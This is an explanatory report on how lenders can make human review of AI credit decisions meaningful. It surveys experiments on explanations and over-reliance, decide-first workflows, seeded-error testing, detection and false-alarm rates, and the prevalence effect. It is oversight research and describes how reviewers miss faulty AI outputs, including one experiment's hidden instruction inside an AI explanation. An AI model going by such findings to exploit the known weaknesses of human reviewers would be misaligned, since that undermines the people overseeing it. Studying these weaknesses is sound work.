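- The *combined explanation with a rule* also gave the exact decision rule, such as accepting anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past two years.

The algorithm had correctly accepted one applicant and correctly refused another, but its other three refusals were wrong. In one, it had used a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it had relied entirely on debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000 and low card use. In the last, it had left out an income of £280,000.

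| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the wrong input data | 92% | +2 points | +2 | 0 |
| Caught the over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught the ignored feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than 90% of participants judged the two correct decisions correctly, whichever explanation they had. The explanations mainly affected how well people caught faulty logic, and people given the fullest one were the worst at it. Yet they were more confident than people given the data-centric version, and more of them thought they had enough information. A lender that chose the explanation its underwriters preferred could easily end up with the one that makes them worst at catching faulty logic.

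Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that a simple error is easier to spot when there is less to read. The features-based and combined tables were shorter than the data-centric one, which might be why people found the wrong data slightly more often with them. The other is that explaining the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense. They present both as speculative because they didn't design the trial to test them.

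The evidence for the second hypothesis is stronger. The two combined explanations differed only in whether they included the rule, and adding it cut detection of over-reliance from 71% to 59% and of the ignored feature from 36% to 31%. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found something similar in an earlier series of experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. Those who saw it were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

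The FCA's results may also have another cause, because the tables in its *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) differ in what they leave out. The data-centric table shows annual income beside the past applicants' average of £43,166, which makes an income of £280,000 hard to miss. The other tables omit every item the algorithm didn't use, including income. Participants could still find the income in the profile, but the explanation no longer drew their attention to it, so some of the 11- and 15-point falls may come from the missing row. Either way, a lender should show its underwriters the information the model ignored as well as the factors that drove the score.

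Every group in the trial had an explanation, so we can't tell whether any of the explanations was better than none. There was only one case of each kind of error, so the 51% may reflect that particular applicant as much as ignored features in general. The participants were lay people judging simplified cases, and a decision counted as wrong if it conflicted with the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment.

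Three of the five decisions were also wrong, which is far more than a working lender should expect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and underwriters over-rely on the AI as often as the data-centric group did. They would catch about 38 of the 50. But 6% of that group challenged the correct refusal, and at that rate the underwriters would reverse 57 of the 950 correct refusals, more than the number of wrong ones they caught. The 6% is the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, and a high detection rate means little without it.

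### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested lay people on loan applications from a public dataset. They divided 288 participants into six groups. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Each of the other four saw all this and one type of explanation, either similar applicants, Shapley values, a rule or counterfactuals. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided eight more for a small bonus. The researchers chose these eight so that the AI was wrong about three.

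Participants with AI help made the right decision on those three only 27.9%, 27.1% and 14.6% of the time, an average of 23%. On the five where the AI was right, they agreed with it 69% of the time on average, a false alarm rate of 31%. They therefore overrode the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 52%, and they would have scored 62.5% by following the AI every time.

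The confidence figure probably accounts for much of this. People followed the AI far more readily when it reported high confidence, but it did so for two of its three wrong recommendations and reported low confidence for three of its five correct ones. A lender that displays a confidence figure should first check that it is lower when the model is wrong. Automation bias may not be the whole explanation, because the mistakes came from a real model, and an applicant who misleads a model may also mislead a person working without one.

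None of the explanations clearly solved the problem. Shapley values did not significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactuals came closer, but their effect also missed the threshold the researchers had set for their main tests, and participants found them harder to understand than Shapley values.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviewees could usually read what an explanation showed, but they tended to invent answers to questions it didn't cover. One saw that three features had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase them. But the explanation used Shapley values, which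 don't show how the score would respond to a change.

The researchers then tested 316 people online. Some saw a chart of feature importance, and others saw ICE curves, which plot how one applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. For six of the ten test questions, the explanation did not contain the answer, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

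| Preparation before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised: feature importance | Unanswerable questions recognised: ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat with an assistant that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chat with an assistant that also supplied an explanation that could answer the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

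Nobody had the assistant during the test, so the improvement came from what people had learned. They also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they weren't simply answering "cannot tell" more often on every question. But the test measured whether they understood the explanations, and included no wrong credit decisions for them to catch.

Giving people more explanations wasn't enough by itself. When the interviewees could see three kinds of explanation side by side, they often settled on a favourite and used it for everything, and sometimes took another chart as confirmation of a mistaken reading. This suggests training underwriters on real files and including questions they can't answer from the screen, such as how far the score would rise if the applicant paid off a debt.

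### Why explanations helped on law-school questions

One recent result is much more favourable to explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered four of them incorrectly. The researchers counted how often students rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the correct one, which they call recovery.

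| What students saw | Recovered from a wrong AI answer | Agreed with a correct AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 68.3% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Students who saw these explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone, and no other group was more accurate than the AI.

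Each group had 20 students, and each student received four wrong answers from the AI, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% means 38 recoveries out of 80 instead of 22. The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which may be an error, so it is hard to judge how strong the recovery result is on its own. Recovery also understates detection, since a student could notice that the AI was wrong and then choose another wrong option. Even so, students with the best explanations failed to recover from more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

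The same researchers ran a similar experiment with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing shape in a pattern. The group that saw a language model's explanations had the *lowest* recovery rate, 16.2%, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In a smaller study with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised confidence but left accuracy about the same.

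Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, while someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. They also point out that they can't isolate the cause, because the experiments used different models and explanations of different quality.

Another difference, which probably matters more for lending, is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. If the AI argues for a wrong option, a careful reader can compare each step with the passage and find the one that doesn't follow. The FCA's participants could check the input data in the same way, and nearly all of them caught the wrong data. They had no comparable way to check how much weight a large income should have relative to a debt collection account, and they caught errors of this kind much less often.

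On this view, an explanation helps when it makes a claim the reviewer can check against evidence in front of her. She can check "Repayments would take 46% of income, above the 40% limit" if the tax return is on the same screen. Without the tax return, the statement only gives her a plausible-sounding reason to agree. *AutoAnalysis* gives some evidence that explanations can be useful, since experiments in which the AI explained its output showed larger gains over people working alone. But those experiments also differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

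### Deciding before seeing the score

The order of the review may matter as much as its content. An underwriter who sees a score of 572 first may then look for signs of trouble in the bank statements. If she reads the file and writes down a provisional decision before seeing the score, the score can't influence that decision.

One of the apartment experiments supports this order. When people estimated a price before seeing the model, those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people noticed the odd combination of rooms before the formula overwhelmed them. In their last experiment, they kept the usual order but labelled the unusual apartments as outliers, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. A lender could similarly label files unlike most of those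 the model learned from, such as one from a self-employed applicant with irregular income. This takes less work than changing the order, but it won't help reviewers catch a false figure that looks ordinary.

People who decide first still have to respond well when the model disagrees. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant chose, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. When the two disagreed, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own.

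The format of the explanation had a large effect on whether they switched. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). These groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, but the result is a reason to show an underwriter a well-written memo only after she has formed her own view.

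For some participants, the explanation also contained a hidden test, an instruction to choose the plainly wrong option. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. It also came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen. Participants had little reason to read on when the AI agreed with them, and they spent only about half as long on their second decision.

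This points to a weakness in deciding first. Suppose the underwriter works from a summary in which software has recorded the plumber's profit as £13,000. She provisionally refuses and is reassured when the model also recommends refusal, but both have relied on the same false figure. Deciding first gives her an independent view only if she works from the original documents.

Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, and that those who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer about half the time. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which making people think for themselves, for example by deciding first, reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, though participants liked it less.

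At the plumber's lender, the underwriter could roughly guess a hidden score before opening the file, because only files in the middle band reach her. The lender could make her guess less reliable by mixing in some files from outside the band.

### Showing evidence for and against

A lender's software could also set out the evidence for and against each possible decision instead of recommending one. The underwriter would then weigh that evidence.

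In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried this on a different legal task, asking 450 people in Germany to find illegal posts in a social media feed and choose the law each one broke. One group received a single suggestion from the AI with a reason, another received arguments from it for and against several laws, and the third had no AI. Each participant with AI help saw one illegal post that the AI got right and one it got wrong.

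| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the correct law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point improvement when the AI was wrong is larger than the 20-point gain from explanations on the law-school questions. It is also more impressive, because in those cases the researchers gave the wrong law stronger supporting arguments and played down the alternatives. The benefit was greatest when the AI's choice was nearly right, which is also when a single suggestion misled people most.

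Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. It gained 28 points when the AI was wrong and lost 4.7 when it was right, although that loss could be chance. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong and every mistake matters equally, the two balance when

28*p* = 4.7 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 14%

On these figures, arguments for and against improve overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. It might be wrong that often about applicants in a lender's uncertain middle band, but probably not about those the lender's model scores most confidently.

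For the bakery loan, the software might list steady sales and a clean payment record in favour, and the hotel's cancelled contract against. The underwriter would then have to decide how much the cancellation matters, instead of reading a case for approval that never mentions it. But if the software overlooks the hotel's email, it won't list the cancellation. The misread profit of £66,000 would still look like a point in favour. Listing arguments for and against helps a reviewer weigh the evidence she has, but doesn't help her check whether it is true or complete.

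The arguments also didn't make people better at explaining their decisions. Trained assessors rated participants' written reasons and found no reliable difference between the three groups. A lender shouldn't assume that better decisions will come with better written reasons, or judge a review mainly by how well the underwriter writes it up.

### Checking source documents

A reviewer can discover that the plumber earned £31,000, not £13,000, only by checking the original documents. The closest evidence here on how well people do this is the FCA's case of wrong input data. With each kind of explanation, at least 92% of participants caught the error, a higher rate than for any other error in these experiments.

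That figure is probably close to the best a lender could hope for, because the check was easy. The correct information was in a short profile alongside the explanation, and participants had been told to treat it as true. An underwriter may have to find the right line in a forty-page bank statement and work out whether the statement or the credit file is wrong, which none of the experiments described here asked people to do.

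A lender can make its check more like the FCA's by putting each important figure next to an image of the document it came from. The underwriter can then compare the two numbers without having to search for the original. She still has to look through the rest of the file for anything the software missed.

This arrangement also divides the work sensibly. The model weighs hundreds of past cases, which people do badly, and the underwriter establishes the facts about one applicant. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone, though this finding is also exploratory.

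The three arrangements can be combined, though finding the time is difficult. An underwriter could verify the main figures, write down a provisional decision, and only then see the score with the evidence on each side.

### How many files fit into a day

Extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the experiment on university students, people who took less than two seconds over their final choice were right 75% of the time, and those who took more than twenty were right 67% of the time. They probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this doesn't show that taking longer makes decisions worse. Extra time matters mainly because it lets an underwriter make checks she otherwise couldn't, so it may not help much if all she has is a score and a memo.

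The underwriter with 120 files to review in a 480-minute day has four minutes for each if she takes no breaks. Suppose that a proper document check takes twelve minutes: three to compare income with the tax return, three to confirm that the entries in the credit file belong to the applicant, four to read the bank statements, and two to rerun the score and decide. At that rate, she can review 40 files a day.

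| Arrangement | Minutes per file | Files in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score and memo only | 4 | 120 |
| Evidence for and against, if it takes 16% longer, as in the experiment on illegal posts | 4.6 | about 104 |
| Provisional decision first, allowing an extra minute | 5 | 96 |
| Document check | 12 | 40 |
| Document check and provisional decision first | 13 | 36 |

Changing what the underwriter sees, or the order in which she sees it, takes fairly little extra work. But checking documents cuts her output by two-thirds. If 120 files kept arriving each day, the queue would grow by 80 a day, and an American lender would soon miss its 30-day deadline for decisions.

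She could instead give some files a full check and glance at the others for two minutes. With *k* full checks,

12*k* + 2 × (120 − *k*) = 480, so *k* = 24

She would review the other 96 applicants too quickly to consider their documents. A British lender would struggle to call that meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft test.

Checking all 120 files properly takes 24 hours, which is a day's work for three underwriters. If an underwriter costs £30 an hour, the two extra ones cost £480 a day. Of every 31 loans the plumber's lender makes to people whose correct score is 600, typically 30 earn £400 each and one loses £6,000, so the average profit is about £194 per loan. The extra underwriters cover their cost if they approve three such applicants a day whom the four-minute review would have wrongly refused. Preventing one bad loan every twelve days would also cover it. Neither calculation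 includes the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant.

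## Testing whether reviewers detect errors

A lender that hires two more underwriters still has to find out whether they catch more wrong outputs. It can do this by planting errors and counting how many the underwriters correct. It can't learn this from its ordinary records, because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston has tested its analysts since 2015. Its quality staff make up cases with known answers, such as a blood sample with a known amount of alcohol, and submit them as if they came from the police. They aim for these cases to make up about 5% of the monthly caseload. By the end of 2018, the analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests.

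The laboratory also runs the announced tests that its accreditation requires, but people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more mistakes on samples disguised as routine work than on announced test samples.

### The procedure

The plumber's lender could run a similar test in six steps:

1. List the errors that matter, starting with mistakes the system has already made. The list should include wrong input data, faulty logic, omissions, and breaches of law or policy.
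2. Build the cases. A small team outside the underwriting department copies closed files whose facts it has verified, changes the names, and plants one error in each. It writes down the right answer and where in the file the evidence is.
3. Prepare correct cases with equal care. Without them, an underwriter who rejected everything would get full marks.
4. Mix both kinds into the normal queue, unannounced.
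5. Score the decisions by rules written in advance.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the screen, the memo template, the caseload or the team.

To plant an omission in the bakery memo, the tester leaves the hotel's cancellation email in the file and makes sure the memo ignores it. If the tester deleted the email as well, no underwriter could catch the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly distinguishes whether a warning sign is accessible from whether the person notices it. When an underwriter misses an error, the lender should therefore record whether the underwriter had opened the relevant document.

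The test files must also look real. Houston's analysts recognised some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly spotting a test, charges them $1 for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons to improve later cases. Loan reviewers could similarly recognise a test if the same invented employer appeared in three files in a week.

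Scoring should cover the underwriter's reasons as well as the verdict. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave forged documents to three experienced loan reviewers. The reviewers marked 15 documents as suspicious, but in three cases they were suspicious of something that was also in the genuine original, such as a large transfer. Counting only verdicts would have scored those three forgeries as detected, even though the reviewers hadn't noticed them.

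A narrow scoring rule can also hide a real mistake. The Houston laboratory counted all 901 cases as satisfactory, even though a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work in one drugs case. The laboratory found the oversight when it reviewed the completed case, and added another check.

### Setting the right answer without waiting for repayment

The lender won't know for years whether the plumber would repay, and one repayment record says little about whether the lending decision was right. At odds of 11 to 1 in favor of repayment, about 8 in every 100 such loans default. If the testers counted those eight approvals as errors, they would be marking underwriters down for bad luck.

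The testers can instead check whether the output follows from the true facts and the lender's own rules. If the software read the plumber's profit of £31,000 as £13,000, the output rests on a false figure whether or not the plumber would have repaid. The testers rerun the model with the correct figure and keep the case if the recommendation changes. A policy breach is even simpler to check, since repayments at 46% of income exceed a 40% cap. For the client two years from retirement, the testers can correct her withdrawal date and look up the allocation in the firm's own table, which gives 45% in shares.

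No document can show how much a new contract should offset two missed payments. In such cases, three experienced underwriters can each decide alone, with the whole file and plenty of time, and the testers can keep the cases on which all three agree. If each underwriter is right 85% of the time and they err independently, they agree on 62% of files and are wrong on only about 1 in 180 of those. However, underwriters who trained at the same lender may share a prejudice against irregular incomes. The files they agree on are probably also easier, so the test may overstate how well reviewers handle difficult judgements.

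*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) treats the lack of an agreed true outcome as a serious obstacle to judging human oversight. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias. That conclusion is plausible for a dispute about fairness but too pessimistic for a misread tax return. A lender could give the same file to two groups of underwriters and show only one group the wrong recommendation. If that group accepted the £13,000 far more often, the recommendation would be the likely cause.

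### Keeping test files away from real applicants

The lender shouldn't plant errors in live applications, because if the underwriter missed one, a real person could be refused a loan. The testers could correct the decision before it went out, but the applicant would wait longer, and a mistake in the testers' list of planted errors could let a wrong refusal through.

Copies of closed files under invented names avoid this, but they can contaminate other records. Houston limits its fingerprint tests to property and non-violent crimes, because its examiners search prints from those cases only in the local database. It also checks DNA profiles against an internal list so that test samples don't enter the national database.

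A lender needs similar barriers. It should use a stored credit report instead of requesting a new one, and its systems should block payments and letters for test files. It must also keep these files out of its lending statistics and the data it uses to train the next model. Someone must be available to answer if an underwriter calls the invented applicant. For the same reason, Houston warns the police officer whose name appears on a test request.

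Test files also take up time that underwriters could spend on real applicants. If 5% of 120 daily files are tests and each takes twelve minutes to review, underwriters spend 72 minutes a day on them. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a scheme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff.

Wealth managers have a further difficulty because an adviser who knows her clients would notice that a test client was invented. The firm can instead add test files to the queue of a central team that checks recommendations before clients receive them. To test the advisers themselves, the firm would usually have to tell them about the exercise, and they might then try harder than usual.

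### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

Suppose the lender's underwriters catch 42 of 60 seeded errors. Their detection rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%, but another 60 errors might have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

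This gives a range from about 57.5% to 80%.

The underwriters also wrongly reject 5% of the correct outputs, which is their false alarm rate. Someone who becomes more suspicious will usually raise both rates, so neither rate alone measures skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from willingness to raise an alarm, combines them. The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects everything above some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

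d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. If reviewers catch every error, z becomes infinite. To avoid this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing people who work with AI, recommends adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. A result of 14 out of 14 then becomes 14.5 ÷ 15, or 97%.

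The formula assumes that suspicion varies equally among wrong and correct outputs, which may be false. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 airport security officers to flag bags more readily. The officers' d′ fell, although the instruction should have changed only their threshold. The researchers recommend also reporting a related measure that allows for unequal variation:

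dₐ = √( 2 ÷ (1 + *s*²) ) × [ z(detection rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate) ]

They suggest *s* = 0.5 for baggage screening, which would give the underwriters a dₐ of 1.7. If a new screen layout changed their detection rate to 82% and their false-alarm rate to 20%, dₐ would stay at 1.7 but d′ would fall from 2.2 to 1.8. The right value of *s* for loan files is unknown, so a lender should always publish the detection and false-alarm rates beside d′.

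### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose 2% of 1,000 live outputs are wrong, and the underwriters perform as they did in the test. They correct 14 of the 20 wrong outputs and miss 6. They also reject 5% of the 980 correct outputs, which introduces 49 new errors. The number of errors therefore rises from 20 to 55.

The review corrects 14 errors but wrongly reverses 49 decisions, so it can still be worthwhile if an uncorrected error costs more than 49 ÷ 14 = 3.5 times as much as a wrongful reversal. At the plumber's lender, approving someone whose true odds of repayment are 5 to 1 loses £667 on average, while wrongly refusing someone with odds of 30 to 1 gives up £194. The ratio is about 3.4, so the review would lose slightly more money than it saved, even before counting wages or the harm to the refused applicant.

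The result depends heavily on how common errors are. If more than one output in fifteen were wrong, the same underwriters would reduce the total number of errors. A lender may therefore end up with fewer errors by reviewing only its uncertain cases than by reviewing every case.

It also depends on the reviewers' threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best one. If correct decisions bring no separate benefit, a reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is at least this many times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one:

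(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If 2% of outputs are wrong and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, reviewers should reject an output only when the evidence they see is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. The tested underwriters reject at a ratio of only about 3.4. The table keeps their d′, the measure of how well they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, the same and changes only this threshold.

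| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 18 | 184 | 186 |
| 70% | 5% | 14 | 49 | 55 |
| 51% | 1.6% | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 24% | 0.2% | 5 | 2 | 17 |

If a missed error and a false alarm cost the same, the best threshold is in the last row, where underwriters catch only about 5 of the 20 errors. A lender that set a target of 90% detection without limiting false alarms would push its underwriters towards the first row. The exact figures depend on the assumption of normal curves, especially in the last row, where false alarms are very rare.

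### How many seeded errors a test needs

If the underwriters' true detection rate were 80%, they would have a 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4% chance of catching 14 seeded errors in a row. Catching all 14 therefore supports a rate of at least 80% at one-sided 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 90%, the lender needs 29 seeded errors, all of them caught. If the underwriters miss any, the lender needs more errors to support the same rate.

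| Errors missed | Seeded errors needed to support at least 80% | Seeded errors needed to support at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |

The lender has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it kept adding cases until the result looked good, the 95% would no longer hold.

Estimating the false alarm rate requires a larger sample because the rate applies to nearly all live outputs. If the 5% came from 3 rejections among 60 correct cases, the Wilson interval would run from 1.7% to 13.7%, or 17 to 134 spoiled outputs per 1,000. With 20 rejections among 400 correct cases, the range would narrow to 32 to 74 per 1,000.

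An overall detection rate can also conceal a serious weakness. The 60 errors might break down like this:

| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 15 of 15 |
| Breach of policy | 14 of 15 |
| Faulty logic | 9 of 15 |
| Omission | 4 of 15 |

If half of the live errors were omissions, a fifth wrong data, a fifth faulty logic and a tenth policy breaches, the same underwriters would catch about 55% of them rather than 70%. Fifteen cases are also too few for a firm conclusion about omissions, since the interval for their detection rate runs from 11% to 52%.

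If three underwriters share 60 errors, each sees only 20, which is too few to rank them reliably. The 60 results also aren't fully independent, because one person may repeatedly miss the same kind of error.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-assisted legal drafting, argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from a known population. That is a good reason not to infer one memo's accuracy from the last one's. But a seeded-error test measures how often reviewers notice a particular kind of error, which is more repeatable. The test predicts live performance badly if the planted errors differ from the ones the system makes.

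### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A test that contains too many errors can overstate how well reviewers detect them, even if the errors are realistic. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where cancer was common. The radiologists in live screening missed a much higher share of the same cancers.

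Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies may have exaggerated this shift. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) didn't reliably change. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices.

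If the underwriters used a higher threshold in live work, they would catch fewer errors, perhaps 51% instead of 70%, as the table of thresholds shows. They would also raise fewer false alarms, so the review wouldn't necessarily be worse. But a lender that relied on the test result would overestimate how many errors its underwriters catch.

People may also stop looking sooner. An underwriter who has opened 200 tax returns and found that every figure matched has little reason to open the next one. People seem especially likely to miss extremely rare items, as Mitroff and Biggs found in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security.

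Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks in which people search images, and loan review may differ. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each case whether they had been right. They also cite a face-matching study in which the prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. Underwriters seldom learn that they missed an error, so the effect on them might be smaller.

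Seeding makes errors more common. If 2% of 120 files a day are wrong, underwriters see an average of 2.4 real errors a day. If half of the six daily test files also contain an error, the lender gets its 60 seeded errors in 20 working days but more than doubles the number of errors underwriters see. Planting one error every four days would add only about 10%, but the test would take 240 working days, nearly a year. A lender could run the slow test to estimate live performance and use faster, announced exercises to compare screens.

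### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant errors in live work on a large scale. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells the officer that the threat was fake. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many European airports use the results under EU rules to identify officers who fall below a minimum detection rate. These officers must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

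At the airport they studied, officers detected 88% of the fake threats. However, 51 officers who rated a sample of the images considered about a third of them unrealistic in some way. For example, the software had sometimes placed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If officers can recognise a fake because it looks odd, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon.

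Other tests have produced far worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, but it is a good reason not to treat the detection of fake threats as proof that screeners detect real ones.

Fake threats used to test screeners may also improve their detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners found more weapons during a burst of threats, and the gain lasted after threats became rare again. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 trials with known targets, either together or spread through the task, helped the students find more of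 the other, rare targets. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that appeared more often in the added trials.

A lender that planted only misread incomes might therefore train its underwriters to check incomes without improving their detection of other errors. It should vary the planted errors and reserve some types for measurement. Even then, planting errors may not improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

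### What to compare the reviewers with

The lender can't tell from a 70% detection rate whether the AI's recommendation made the underwriters better or worse. To find out, it needs to run the same cases through four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the comparison helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Reviewer without AI | Whether the recommendation leads reviewers towards its errors |
| AI alone | Whether human review improves the final decisions |
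| Reviewer with AI output but no explanation | The starting point for judging the explanation |
| Reviewer with AI output and explanation | Whether the explanation raises detection, false alarms or both |

The lender should assign cases to reviewers at random, and no reviewer should see the same case twice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment on loan approvals, each participant instead decided first without AI and then with it. This design needs fewer people, but deciding first may change how they use the AI's advice.

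Comparing reviewed decisions with those of the AI alone can mislead if every test file contains a planted error, because the AI is then always wrong and any reviewer who catches an error looks like an improvement. The lender has to weight the results by how common errors are in live work. In the worked example, review then raises errors from 20 to 55 per 1,000.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares reviewers who saw an AI's recommendation with reviewers who worked unaided. A default judgment lets a creditor win a debt case when the borrower doesn't respond, and the reviewers checked whether the creditor had met the legal requirements. On cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, reviewers who saw it generally did slightly worse than those who didn't. Without the unaided group, the test couldn't have separated the AI's influence from the difficulty of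 the cases.

Two screens can also produce equal accuracy while changing how much evidence people want before they act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that experts were not immune to such shifts. The lender should therefore compare detection and false alarm rates separately. It also needs enough cases to see a difference. Distinguishing 50% detection from 70% takes roughly 90 seeded errors in each arrangement, for the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350. (The FCA's trial of four explanations needed 2,215 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points.)

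The test should include an AI checker as a separate condition if the lender might use one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in short briefs on company results and asked a language model to check them. The model caught a third of the errors with one lookup in the companies' accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. An underwriter who is compared with such a checker needs the same access to documents.

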